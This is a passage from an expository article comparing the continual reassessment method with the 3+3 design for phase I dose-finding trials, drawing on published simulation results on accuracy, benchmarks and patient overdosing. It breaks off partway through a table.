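Pooling matters more in the two trials described earlier. In both, three patients at dose 3 had no DLT, so the 3+3 rule moves up to dose 4. With the three-value model, the trial with no DLTs at doses 1 and 2 also moves up, because the estimates at doses 3 and 4 are 0.14 and 0.26. The trial with one DLT in six patients at each of those lower doses stays at dose 3, because its estimates are 0.28 and 0.43. Jaki and colleagues trace the word "continual" in the method's name to this repeated analysis of all the data.

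The CRM's other possible advantage is that investigators keep treating patients near the estimated MTD. Under the 3+3 rule, they treat at most six patients at a dose before recommending or rejecting it. If the true DLT rate at dose 3 is 0.25, the observed rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points among six patients and 10 points among 18. A CRM trial that continues at dose 3 can therefore correct an unlucky start, which a 3+3 trial that has already stopped can't do. But this advantage requires more patients, and they help most if the trial has already settled near the right dose.

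The prior affects how quickly the trial reacts to new results. Investigators can instead fit the model without a prior by maximum likelihood, choosing the value of θ that makes the results so far most probable. The table compares the two approaches after three more patients at dose 3.

| DLTs in the next three patients | Total at dose 3 | Estimate at dose 3, three-value prior | Next dose | Estimate at dose 3, maximum likelihood | Next dose |
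|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 of 9 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.39 | 2 |

With the three-value prior, the trial leaves dose 3 only if all three patients have a DLT, because the data have to outweigh the half of the prior weight that was on the skeleton being exactly right. The maximum likelihood fit reacts more strongly, although the moves to dose 4 in the first row and to dose 2 in the third are both decided by very small margins. Many clinicians would hesitate to treat a tenth patient at a dose that had caused DLTs in four of nine, whatever the model estimated.

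Investigators can calculate such tables before the trial begins. Wheeler and colleagues call them dose transition pathways and recommend that the trial team review them for decisions it would find unacceptable, then adjust the design. This partly answers the complaint that nobody at the bedside can check a model's decisions, though someone still has to run the software.

### Why one parameter can be enough

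The model describes five unknown DLT rates with a single parameter. O'Quigley and Conaway argue that the design leaves little choice. As the trial goes on, nearly all new patients receive the same dose, so the investigators learn about the DLT rate at that dose and almost nothing about the others. In a two-parameter model, such as a logistic curve with a free slope and intercept, infinitely many combinations of parameter values match that one rate. The extra parameter then depends on the prior, or makes the fit unstable.

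In simulations by O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher, the one-parameter model worked better in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when a two-parameter model had generated the results. According to Wheeler and colleagues, a two-parameter model probably estimates the whole curve better but may take longer to reach the MTD. They add that a one-parameter model tends to escalate faster, which puts patients at higher risk of DLTs.

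Brock compares a power model, a one-parameter logistic model and a two-parameter logistic model, using the skeleton above and five invented patients. Two patients took dose 3 and one took dose 4, all without a DLT. Two took dose 5, and one of them had a DLT. The average estimates of DLT probability at dose 5 ranged from 0.33 to 0.42, with the two-parameter model giving the highest, but in every fit the estimate for dose 4 was closest to the target.

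The example with three values of θ favors the CRM because the skeleton already has the right shape for the invented ladder used throughout. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a simulated trial from 1996 in which the skeleton was wrong. The trial had six dose levels and a target rate of 0.20. The skeleton put the rate at level 3 at 0.20, but the true rate there was 0.45. The MTD was level 2, with a true rate of 0.22.

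The first nine patients were treated in groups of three. None had a DLT at levels 1 and 2, but two of three did at level 3. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ was then 0.715, which put the DLT rate at 0.15 for level 2 and 0.32 for level 3. The remaining seven patients therefore received level 2. After all 16 patients, the estimated rate at level 2 was 0.21, close to the true value, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The trial found the right dose despite a bad guess, but the DLT rate at that dose was still very uncertain after ten patients had received it.

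In 1996 Shen and O'Quigley proved that the CRM eventually settles on the MTD if the value of θ that reproduces each dose's true DLT rate falls in the range for which the model recommends the true MTD. The invented ladder meets this condition. Its true rates differ from the skeleton only at dose 2 (0.10 rather than 0.12), so the values are 1.09 for dose 2 and 1 for the others, all between the required 0.82 and 1.24. In the six-level trial, only the value for level 2 falls in the required range, yet the trial still found the MTD, so the condition isn't necessary for success. O'Quigley and Conaway add that under much weaker conditions the method settles on some dose with a DLT rate close to the MTD's.

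These results apply to very large trials, but a phase I trial may have 20 patients. They don't show how often a trial of that size picks the right dose, or how much a poor skeleton worsens its performance, so statisticians have to simulate such trials.

### The versions that simulations test

The original CRM starts at the dose whose DLT risk in the skeleton is closest to the target, treats one patient at a time and can skip doses. In the worked example, the first patient would have received dose 3. Few clinicians accept this approach in a first trial in people, and some early simulations found that it caused too many DLTs. Most later comparisons test a more cautious version.

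The most common changes are to start at the lowest dose and to forbid skipping an untried dose. Wheeler and colleagues illustrate the reason with a leukaemia trial that had five doses of the drug ssHHT, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² per day. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without a DLT, the model recommended the highest, which was twelve times as large. The investigators gave the next group 3 mg/m² instead. Iasonos and colleagues simulated the original CRM with and without a limit of one level at a time, and found that the limit didn't affect its performance.

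In some designs, the investigators choose the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target without exceeding it, which reduces the risk of overdosing but can slow the trial. Under another common rule, called coherence, the next patient never gets a higher dose than one that has just caused a DLT.

Treating patients in groups of two or three saves time because investigators don't have to wait for each patient's result before treating the next, but they update the model less often. Iasonos and colleagues also tested a compromise that let a new patient start while one earlier result was still outstanding. When two or three patients joined each month, the compromise and the designs with groups of three finished about five months sooner, on average, than the designs that waited for each result before treating the next patient.

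A two-stage design follows a simple escalation rule until the first DLT, then uses the model. Maximum likelihood requires this first stage because it can't give a usable estimate until at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. Before the first DLT, the likelihood keeps rising as θ rises, and the estimated DLT rates all shrink towards zero. In the rViscumin trial, the first ten patients took successively higher doses without a DLT, and the investigators didn't write the skeleton until the eleventh patient had one.

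Designs also differ in when they stop. The simplest rule fixes the number of patients in advance. Iasonos and colleagues used 20, and in 12 to 26 percent of their simulated trials the final recommendation differed from the dose the twentieth patient had received, so the estimate was still changing. They also tried a precision-based rule, which ended the trial once the 90 percent interval for the DLT rate at the estimated MTD lay entirely between 0.10 and 0.35, or once the total number of patients reached six times the number of dose levels. In the scenarios with five doses, 67 to 80 percent of trials reached the maximum of 30 patients.

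Most designs add a safety rule that stops the trial if the drug appears too toxic even at the lowest dose. In the version described in *The Randomized CRM* (2014), the trial stops if the posterior probability that the lowest dose's DLT rate exceeds a set threshold is above a set limit. Wheeler and colleagues suggest stopping when there is at least a 90 percent chance that the lowest dose's DLT rate is above the target.

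In *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) combined several of these changes to make their CRM as similar to the 3+3 as possible. The table compares their version with those of Iasonos and colleagues.

| Version | First dose | Patients per group | Skipping on the way up | End of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM with limited steps (Iasonos and colleagues) | Dose guessed to be closest to target | 1 | No | 20 patients, or precision rule |
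| Extended CRM (Iasonos and colleagues) | Lowest | 1 or 2 per dose at first, then 1 | Allowed once the model takes over | 20 patients, or precision rule |
| Restricted CRM (Iasonos and colleagues) | Lowest | 1 | No | 20 patients, or precision rule |
| CRM in groups (Iasonos and colleagues) | Lowest | 3 | One level at a time | At least 6 patients at the MTD |
| Two-stage CRM (James and colleagues) | Lowest | 3 until the first DLT, then 1 | No | When a seventh patient would receive the same dose |

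James and colleagues also chose the highest dose with an estimated DLT rate of at most 33 percent, rather than the dose whose estimated rate was closest to a target. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) tested a much smaller trial, with three doses, groups of two or three patients, and at most 18 patients in total.

In practice, the model's choice is only a recommendation. Wheeler and colleagues advise that a committee of clinicians and researchers see the estimates before each decision and be free to choose another dose, for example because of side effects that fall short of a DLT. Simulated trials usually follow every recommendation, so they test the algorithm without that human check.

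## How often each design finds the true maximum tolerated dose

Three published studies simulated both designs in a total of 15 scenarios. The CRM selected the true MTD more often than the 3+3 in all 15, although in one its lead was a single percentage point. Its median success rate was 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for the 3+3, so even the CRM often selected the wrong dose. The results also depend on which scenarios the analysts chose, because success rates ranged from 20 to 76 percent for the CRM and from 19 to 68 percent for the 3+3.

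### Eight scenarios with five or eight doses

Iasonos and colleagues, most of them at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, wanted to inform the center's policy on which design to use. They set the target at 25 percent. Each CRM trial had 20 patients. The 3+3 trials, which allowed de-escalation, had a median of 18 patients in scenarios 1 to 3 and 27 in scenarios 4 to 6. The 3+3 trials were smaller in scenarios 7 and 8, where the MTD is a lower dose.

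The last three columns of the table give the PCS, in percent.

| Scenario | True MTD | DLT rate one dose below | DLT rate at the MTD | DLT rate one dose above | 3+3 | CRM | CRM in groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose 5 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | 39 | 63 | 61 |
| 2 | Dose 5 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | – | 33 | 67 | 69 |
| 3 | Dose 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | – | 26 | 57 | 63 |
| 4 | Dose 8 of 8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | – | 32 | 61 | 65 |
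| 5 | Dose 8 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.24 | – | 23 | 55 | 56 |
| 6 | Dose 7 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| 7 | Dose 2 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 41 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | Dose 4 of 8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26 | 43 | 47 |

Averaged over the eight scenarios, the 3+3 found the true maximum tolerated dose in 30 percent of trials and the CRM in 52 percent. The version of the CRM that treated patients in groups of three averaged 54 percent. In scenarios 1 to 6, its trials had the same median size as the 3+3 trials, so extra patients can't explain its lead in those scenarios.

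The 3+3 does badly in scenarios 1 to 5 because the MTD is the top dose, and the trial has to get past every dose below it. In scenario 5, the seven lower doses have true DLT rates between 0.035 and 0.19. Multiplying the chances of getting past each one gives a 46 percent chance of reaching the top dose. The trial must then treat six patients there with no more than one DLT, which happens 56 percent of the time. Together, these give the 3+3 a 26 percent chance of finding the MTD, close to the 23 percent in Iasonos and colleagues' simulation.

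With 20 patients, the two versions of the CRM that start at the lowest dose had a PCS within five percentage points of the main version's in every scenario. Longer trials helped more than changing the version. Under the precision-based stopping rule, with its maximum of 30 or 48 patients, the main version's PCS rose from 55 to 70 percent in scenario 5 and from 48 to 64 percent in scenario 7, but by no more than seven points in the other six.

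The scenarios favour the CRM because the MTD is the top dose in five of the eight. In those five, no design can select too high a dose, so escalating quickly has little downside. The CRM led by 24 to 34 points in those scenarios but by only 1, 7 and 17 points in the other three.

The other feature is that, in every scenario, a single value of θ makes the CRM's model correct, or nearly so, at all the doses. In scenario 1, the skeleton was 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. Raising each of these numbers to the power 2.5 gives 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.22 after rounding, which are the true rates. In the other seven scenarios, powers between 0.5 and 2.4 match the true rates to within one percentage point.

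The study is still a real test of the CRM, because the skeletons were often far off. In scenario 1, the skeleton put the MTD at dose 1 when it was actually dose 5, and the CRM still chose dose 5 in 63 percent of trials. This is good evidence that the CRM can recover when investigators overestimate or underestimate the toxicity of all the doses together. But the study doesn't test how the CRM performs when the skeleton has the wrong shape.

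Analysts can avoid hand-picking scenarios by generating them at random. *Comprehensive evaluation of CRM, mTPI, and 3+3 relative to a benchmark* (Horton, 2015) generated 10,000 random curves for eight doses, sorted them into 12 groups of similar curves, and used the average curve of each group as a scenario.

### Why the spacing of the true rates matters

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues generated their true toxicity rates from a logistic, a log-logistic and a linear formula, rather than from the CRM's own model. In all three scenarios, dose 3 is the MTD, and its true rate equals the target of 0.20. The CRM trials had up to 21 patients on the steep and flat curves and up to 24 on the middle one. Trials using the 3+3 without de-escalation averaged 13 to 15 patients.

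In these simulations, the 3+3 found the true maximum tolerated dose in 68 percent of trials on the steep curve, 49 percent on the middle one and 37 percent on the flat one. The CRM found it in 76, 74 and 54 percent, respectively.

To select dose 3 as the maximum tolerated dose, a 3+3 trial has to reach dose 3, move past it and then stop at dose 4, so how often the design selects dose 3 depends on all three steps.

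| Curve | True rates at doses 2, 3 and 4 | Chance of reaching dose 3 | Chance of moving past dose 3 | Chance of stopping at dose 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.04, 0.20, 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.06, 0.20, 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Flat | 0.09, 0.20, 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Most of the fall in accuracy comes from the last step. The trial almost always stops at a dose that causes DLTs in 71 percent of patients, but it continues four times in ten when the dose causes them in 34 percent.

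The CRM has the same difficulty, because close true rates produce similar data. With ten patients at dose 3, the observed DLT rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and on the flat curve dose 4 is only 14 points more toxic. To distinguish the two doses reliably, the midpoint between their rates should be at least two standard errors from dose 3's true rate of 0.20, which would take about 130 patients at dose 3 alone. A model that pools results across doses can reduce this number, but no phase I trial treats close to 130 patients at one dose.

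A flat curve also makes mistakes less serious. Mistakenly recommending dose 4 would expose patients to a 71 percent chance of a DLT on the steep curve, but a 34 percent chance on the flat one. The lowest PCS figures therefore tend to come from scenarios in which a near miss does the least harm.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also tested the modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI), which helps separate the effect of the CRM's model from its other advantages. Like the CRM, mTPI has a target toxicity rate, but investigators raise, keep or lower the dose based only on results at the current dose, without a curve linking the doses. With the same maximum number of patients as the CRM, mTPI chose the correct dose in 76, 63 and 45 percent of trials on the three curves. On the steep curve, the CRM's model therefore added nothing. On the middle curve, the CRM beat the 3+3 by 25 points,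 and mTPI beat it by just over half that. The remaining 11 points may well come from pooling results across doses, or from a skeleton that happened to suit that curve.

A counting rule can also do better with more patients per dose. The same study included a rule that calls for four patients at a dose and sometimes four more. On the steep curve, this rule found the true maximum tolerated dose in 80 percent of trials, more often than the CRM. On the other two curves, it succeeded in 57 and 41 percent of trials, well below the CRM.

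### A four-dose trial in kidney disease

In *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, Spino, Jahnke and colleagues (2016) compared the designs for a rare disease that scars the kidney's filters. They counted a fall of more than 30 percent in the kidney's estimated filtration rate as a DLT and set the target DLT rate at 30 percent. They used only four doses because many drugs for this disease have already been tested for other diseases. They simulated 10,000 trials of each design in each of four scenarios.

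The CRM trials ended when the same dose was selected for the seventh time, which took about 12 patients on average. The 3+3 trials averaged between 10 and 14 patients. These sizes are too similar to explain much of the difference in accuracy.

| True DLT rates at doses 1 to 4 | True MTD | PCS, 3+3 | PCS, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | Dose 2 | 34.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 | Dose 3 or 4 | 46.4 | 72.4 |
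| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | Dose 4 | 30.5 | 42.4 |
| 0.00, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | Dose 3 | 25.0 | 33.9 |

These scenarios help fill the gap left by Iasonos and colleagues. The model from the previous section raises a steadily rising skeleton to a power, so it can't produce a DLT rate of exactly zero or the same rate at two doses. Three of the four scenarios include one or the other. In those three, the CRM outperformed the 3+3 by 28, 26 and 9 points, even though its model couldn't match the true DLT rates exactly.

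In the first scenario, the 3+3 design selected dose 1 as the maximum tolerated dose in half of all trials, even though dose 1 never caused a DLT. This happened because the rule stops about half the time at a dose with a DLT rate of 0.30.

The fourth scenario shows that PCS can be misleading by itself. The CRM's PCS is only nine points higher, but when the CRM misses the MTD it usually selects dose 2, whose toxicity rate of 0.25 is close to the target of 0.30. The 3+3 selects dose 1, which has a toxicity rate of zero, in 40 percent of trials.

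Horton describes an accuracy index that takes the size of each mistake into account. For each dose, the analyst takes the distance between the true DLT rate and the target. With K doses, the formula is:

accuracy index = 1 − K × (sum of distance × chance of naming that dose) ÷ (sum of distances)

A design that always picks a dose exactly on target scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0. The formula, applied to the results of Spino and colleagues, gives the CRM 0.63, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.52 in the four scenarios. The 3+3 scores 0.04, −0.07, 0.17 and −0.13, so in two of the four scenarios it did slightly worse by this measure than picking a dose at random.

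That comparison puts the 3+3 at a disadvantage, because the target toxicity rate of 30 percent is well above the rate at the doses the 3+3 tends to select. In the fourth scenario, the doses it selected had an average true toxicity rate of 17 percent, compared with 28 percent for the CRM.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) gives exact 3+3 results for three doses, each 40 percent larger than the last, with true DLT rates of roughly 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. The design selects the middle dose in 56 percent of trials, the lowest in 34 percent, the highest in 7.5 percent and no dose in about 3 percent. This scenario is fairly easy because the doses are few and well separated. The result falls between those for the steep and middle curves above.

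*Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026) tests variants of the CRM for side effects that appear late, and it includes a much harder scenario. The five doses have true side-effect rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the target is 0.25. The multiplication used above gives an escalation-only 3+3 trial a 16 percent chance of selecting the correct dose, dose 4, and a 52 percent chance of selecting a dose whose rate is within five percentage points of the target.

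Other recent studies compare the CRM, which dates from 1990, with newer designs instead of the 3+3. They most often use the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which checks the observed DLT rate at the current dose against limits calculated in advance. In ten scenarios in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025), the CRM picked the correct dose in 42 to 87 percent of trials, depending on the scenario, and averaged 57 percent. BOIN averaged 50 percent and did worse than the CRM in all ten. The better version of the paper's own design averaged 59 percent, two points more than the CRM.

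*BE-BOIN* reports the opposite ranking. It compares extended versions of the CRM and BOIN that can also give extra patients lower doses and allow for late side effects. On average, the CRM version found the MTD in 52 percent of simulated trials and the BOIN version in 55 percent. The CRM version's results varied more across scenarios, from 38 to 87 percent, compared with 46 to 68 percent for the BOIN version. The CRM version reached 87 percent in a scenario where the MTD was the highest dose, which the study attributes to that version's tendency to escalate aggressively. This supports the concern about Iasonos and colleagues' scenarios, because the MTD was the highest dose in five of them.

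The CRM's average rates of finding the true dose in these studies are close to the 52 percent that Iasonos and colleagues found, even though the scenarios, CRM versions and trial sizes differ. Its lead over the 3+3 is less consistent, and Hinsley found no benefit from the CRM when there were three doses.

### How much accuracy is possible

If a design is right in only 54 percent of trials, the design may be poor, or the scenario may be too hard for any design with so few patients. In 2002, O'Quigley, Paoletti and Maccario proposed the non-parametric benchmark to tell these apart. It is the PCS that investigators could reach if they knew whether each patient would have had a DLT at every dose.

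Horton gives an example with four doses, whose true DLT rates are 0.10, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.39. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each patient to represent their tolerance, and the patient has a DLT at every dose whose true rate is above this number. The third patient's number is 0.222, so this patient would have a DLT at doses 3 and 4 but not at doses 1 and 2. In a real trial, the patient takes just one of these doses. If dose 3 causes a DLT, investigators can assume that dose 4 would have caused one too, but they don't learn whether dose 1 or 2 would have. *Early Phase Dose‐Finding Designs for CAR‐T Cell Therapies* calls this partial information, in contrast to the complete information that the benchmark uses.

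The analyst then calculates the observed DLT rate at each dose over all patients and picks the dose whose rate is closest to the target. In Horton's example with 24 patients, the observed rates are 0.06, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.40. For a target of 0.20, the analyst correctly picks dose 2. Repeating this for many simulated trials gives the benchmark for the scenario.

When only the neighbours of the MTD matter, the benchmark can also be calculated exactly. Let A, B and C be the numbers of patients, out of n, who would have a DLT at the dose below the MTD, at the MTD, and at the dose above it. The benchmark picks the MTD when its observed rate is closer to the target than either neighbour's, which happens when:

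A + B < 2 × n × target < B + C

Two doses can also have the same observed rate. The figures below assume that the analyst then chooses the higher dose if that rate is below the target and the lower dose if it is above. Other rules for breaking ties would reduce the figures by a few points.

The table applies this calculation to the curves of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, using the maximum number of patients in their CRM trials.

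| Curve | Patients | Benchmark | CRM | 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 21 | 92 | 76 | 68 |
| Middle | 24 | 80 | 74 | 49 |
| Flat | 21 | 58 | 54 | 37 |

On the flat curve, even a benchmark with complete information on 21 patients selects the wrong dose in 42 percent of trials, so the CRM does well to select the right one in 54 percent. The CRM finds the right dose 93 percent as often as the benchmark on the middle and flat curves and 83 percent as often on the steep one, while the 3+3 finds it 62 to 74 percent as often.

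The comparison in the table is unfair to the 3+3 in one respect, because its trials were smaller. On the middle curve they averaged 14 patients, and the benchmark for 14 patients is about 67 percent. The 3+3 found the right dose in 49 percent of trials, 18 points below that benchmark. The gap is similar on the invented five-dose ladder, where the benchmark for 15 patients is 56 percent and the 3+3 is right in 36 or 37 percent of trials, depending on the version.

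The benchmark also helps explain why the CRM found the MTD in just 20 percent of trials in scenario 6 of the study by Iasonos and colleagues, where the top two doses are almost equally close to the target. An analyst with complete information on 20 patients, breaking ties at random, would still find the MTD in less than a third of trials. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* includes the benchmark because all designs may do badly in a hard scenario.

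A design can exceed the benchmark in a scenario where it happens to favour the right dose, although Mozgunov, Paoletti and Jaki (2021), in *A benchmark for dose-finding studies with unknown ordering*, describe the benchmark as an upper bound on a design's performance in a given scenario. For example, a design that always recommends dose 2 is right in 100 percent of trials when dose 2 is the MTD. The CRM's skeleton and starting dose can give it a smaller advantage of the same kind. In the first kidney scenario, the CRM scored 62 percent, compared with a benchmark of about 60 percent for 12 patients. A design that beats the benchmark in one scenario will usually do worse in another, which is a further reason to test designs on many scenarios.

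### Too low or too high

The 3+3 more often selects a dose that is too low than one that is too high. Iasonos and colleagues mention earlier work that found the same. The table shows the percentage of trials that erred in each direction, for scenarios in which both errors were possible.

| Scenario | 3+3: too low | 3+3: right | 3+3: too high | CRM: too low | CRM: right | CRM: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
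| Steep curve | 30 | 68 | 2 | 21 | 76 | 3 |
| Middle curve | 32 | 49 | 19 | 18 | 74 | 8 |
| Flat curve | 35 | 37 | 28 | 24 | 54 | 22 |
| Kidney, MTD at dose 2 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 11 | 62 | 27 |
| Kidney, MTD at dose 3 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 54 | 34 | 12 |

In the other two kidney scenarios, the top dose was on target, so any wrong choice was too low. The 3+3 erred in 54 and 70 percent of trials, respectively, and the CRM in 28 and 58 percent. The same was true of the first five scenarios of Iasonos and colleagues, where the 3+3 chose too low a dose, or none, in 61 to 77 percent of trials, and the CRM did so in 33 to 45 percent.

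Iasonos and colleagues don't report the direction of errors in their other three scenarios, but it can be calculated exactly for the 3+3. The 3+3 selects too low a dose, or none, in 63 percent of trials in scenario 6, 44 percent in scenario 7 and 48 percent in scenario 8. It selects too high a dose in 18, 16 and 23 percent, respectively. Even in scenario 7, where the MTD is only the second dose level, errors on the low side are more than twice as common as errors on the high side.

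This tendency is only partly due to the targets of 25 or 30 percent, since it also appears on the three curves with a target of 20 percent.

The CRM names too low a dose less often than the 3+3 in every scenario in the table. It also names too high a dose less than half as often on the middle curve and less often on the flat curve, but about twice as often in the two kidney scenarios. In the first kidney scenario, the CRM names dose 3, whose true DLT rate is 0.40, in 24 percent of trials and dose 4, whose rate is 0.60, in 3 percent. The 3+3 names those doses in 15 percent and 0.6 percent of trials. A team that considered a 40 percent DLT rate unacceptable might reasonably hesitate to use the CRM here, even though it found the true MTD almost twice as often as the 3+3.

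## How many patients are treated above the maximum tolerated dose

Four years after the CRM appeared, Korn, Midthune and colleagues warned in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs* (1994) that it would be worse than the 3+3 for patients in the trial. In their simulations, the CRM treated more patients at very high doses, and its trials took longer. They argued that earlier comparisons hadn't fully tested the designs as investigators would use them.

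Later simulations mostly found that more cautious versions of the CRM treat a smaller share of patients above the MTD than the 3+3 does. The number of overdosed patients differs much less, because CRM trials are often larger. If investigators badly underestimate a drug's toxicity, the CRM can overdose far more people than the 3+3 would.

### The dispute over the original version

Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi responded to Korn and colleagues in 1995 by changing the CRM. In their version, investigators start at the lowest dose, treat patients in groups and raise the dose by one level at a time. Iasonos and colleagues say the changes were meant to reduce the number of DLTs seen with the original CRM. In the 1995 simulations, which used six doses, CRM trials with groups of one, two or three needed 18 to 20 patients, about three more than the 3+3 trials. Piantadosi, Fisher and Grossman (1998)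 wrote that the changes dealt with all the shortcomings that Korn and colleagues had found, but Piantadosi had helped make those changes.

A second reply, *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999), argues that there was no problem to fix, because Korn and colleagues had simulated only a modified version of the CRM that O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher defined in 1990. In its simulations of the 1990 version on the same three dose-toxicity curves, the CRM was both safer and faster than the 3+3.

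One reply changed the CRM to make it safer, and the other defended the original. Later results from Iasonos and colleagues partly support both. Limiting escalation to one level at a time made no difference to performance, as one would expect if the original was already safe. But treating patients in groups of three reduced the number of DLTs in most scenarios, and in one it halved the median from six to three.

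The complaint about duration is strongest when patients join quickly. When fewer than two joined each month and the MTD was near the top of eight doses, the 3+3 trials took longer because they needed more patients.

### Shares and counts

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report the average share of patients treated above the MTD on their three curves. The table also gives the average number of patients treated above it, calculated from their results and the formula for moving up a dose. The 3+3 figures are for the version without de-escalation.

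| Curve | Share above the MTD, 3+3 | Share above the MTD, CRM | Patients above the MTD, 3+3 | Patients above the MTD, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 18% | 9% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Middle | 23% | 15% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Flat | 24% | 16% | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Compared with the 3+3, the CRM halves the share of patients treated above the maximum tolerated dose on the steep curve and cuts it by about a third on the other two. But the number of such patients falls by less than one per trial, because the CRM trials had 21 to 24 patients and the 3+3 trials averaged 13 to 15.

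(Multiplying the average share by the average trial size gives 2.4, 3.2 and 3.5 patients for the 3+3. These figures are a little too low, because the 3+3 trials that climb too high also tend to be the larger ones.)

*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* claims that such designs expose fewer patients than the 3+3 to doses above or below the target. On these three curves, they expose only slightly fewer patients to doses above the target.

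Unless the MTD is the top dose, a 3+3 trial can identify it correctly only by treating some patients above it. For example, to recommend dose 3, investigators must first see at least two DLTs at a higher dose, so every trial that correctly recommends dose 3 treats at least three patients above the MTD. Under the CRM, investigators can recommend dose 3 without trying dose 4. The 3+3 still has this requirement with de-escalation, which lowered the share of patients treated above the MTD only to 16, 21 and 24 percent on the three curves.

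The count is also misleading because the trials differ in size, and the CRM's extra patients help to check the dose before phase II. To match the average size of the CRM trials, each 3+3 trial would have to treat 8 more patients on the steep curve, 10 more on the middle curve and 6 more on the flat curve. If these patients all received the trial's recommended dose, which is too high in 2, 19 and 28 percent of trials, the average number treated above the MTD would rise to about 2.7, 5.5 and 5.8, compared with 1.9, 3.5 and 3.4 under the CRM. On these curves, the CRM therefore overdoses fewer people for the same number treated.

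Conversely, a high share can represent few patients when a trial is very small. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also tested simple accelerated titration, in which investigators give each dose to one patient until the first DLT and then follow the 3+3 rule. This design treated 43 to 49 percent of its patients above the MTD, about twice the share under the 3+3. But its trials averaged only seven to nine patients, so roughly three or four were treated above the MTD, about as many as in a 3+3 trial. The accelerated design mainly reduces the number of patients treated at low doses.

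A design with a rule against overdosing can still treat a large share of patients above the MTD. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) is a model-based design that limits the estimated probability that the next patient's dose is above the MTD. In the same simulations, EWOC treated 12, 30 and 36 percent of patients above the MTD on the three curves, more than the CRM did on all three and more than the 3+3 did on two. The limit applies to the model's estimate, so it protects patients only if the model and its prior are reasonably accurate.

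Liu, Wang and Ji (2019), in *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, found the opposite for a two-parameter logistic model with a similar safeguard. The logistic model, which they called "ultra-conservative", was safer than their own counting design, the i3+3. They measured safety as the average share of patients treated at or below the MTD, over 42 scenarios with six doses. The CRM was about as safe as the i3+3, and the 3+3 was the least safe of the seven designs.

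That result is partly due to the choice of targets. In 14 of the 42 scenarios, Liu and colleagues set the target at 10 percent, well below the DLT rate at the doses the 3+3 tends to select. At that target, a dose with a true DLT rate of 20 percent usually counts as an overdose, but investigators following the 3+3 rule move past it 71 percent of the time. The study also gave the other designs up to 30 patients each, which makes it easier to keep the share of patients treated above the MTD low.

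### More DLTs without more overdosing

Across their eight scenarios, Iasonos and colleagues report a median of two or three DLTs per trial under the 3+3 and three to six under the CRM. They don't report how many patients each design treated above the MTD.

| Scenario | Median patients, 3+3 | Median DLTs, 3+3 | Median DLTs, CRM (20 patients) | Median DLTs, CRM in groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
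| 1 | 18 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In scenarios 1 to 5 the MTD is the top dose, so no design can give anyone a dose above it. The additional DLTs under the CRM therefore can't come from overdosing, and these figures don't support Korn and colleagues.

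The CRM's extra DLTs come from treating more people at the MTD. In scenario 2, the CRM gave the MTD to 55 percent of its 20 patients, or 11 people. The true DLT rate at that dose is 0.25, so we would expect 2.75 DLTs. The 3+3 gave the MTD to 16 percent of about 18 patients, or about three people, who would have 0.7 DLTs on average. The difference of about two DLTs equals the difference between the two designs' medians.

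A DLT at the MTD is a serious side effect, but it does not mean the design assigned too high a dose. Investigators accept the toxicity rate at the MTD because lower doses are less likely to work.

A design can cause more DLTs in total but fewer from overdosing. On the steep curve of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the CRM trials averaged 3.6 DLTs, about 1.4 of them above the MTD, assuming that all the overdosed patients received dose 4. By exact calculation, the 3+3 averages 2.8 DLTs per trial, 1.8 of them above the MTD. Comparing total DLTs would favour the 3+3, even though it causes more of the DLTs that a better choice of dose would have avoided.

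### When the skeleton is too optimistic

In scenario 7, by contrast, the CRM's additional DLTs come largely from overdosing. The MTD is the second of eight doses, and the skeleton greatly underestimates the drug's toxicity.

| Dose | 1 | 2 (MTD) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
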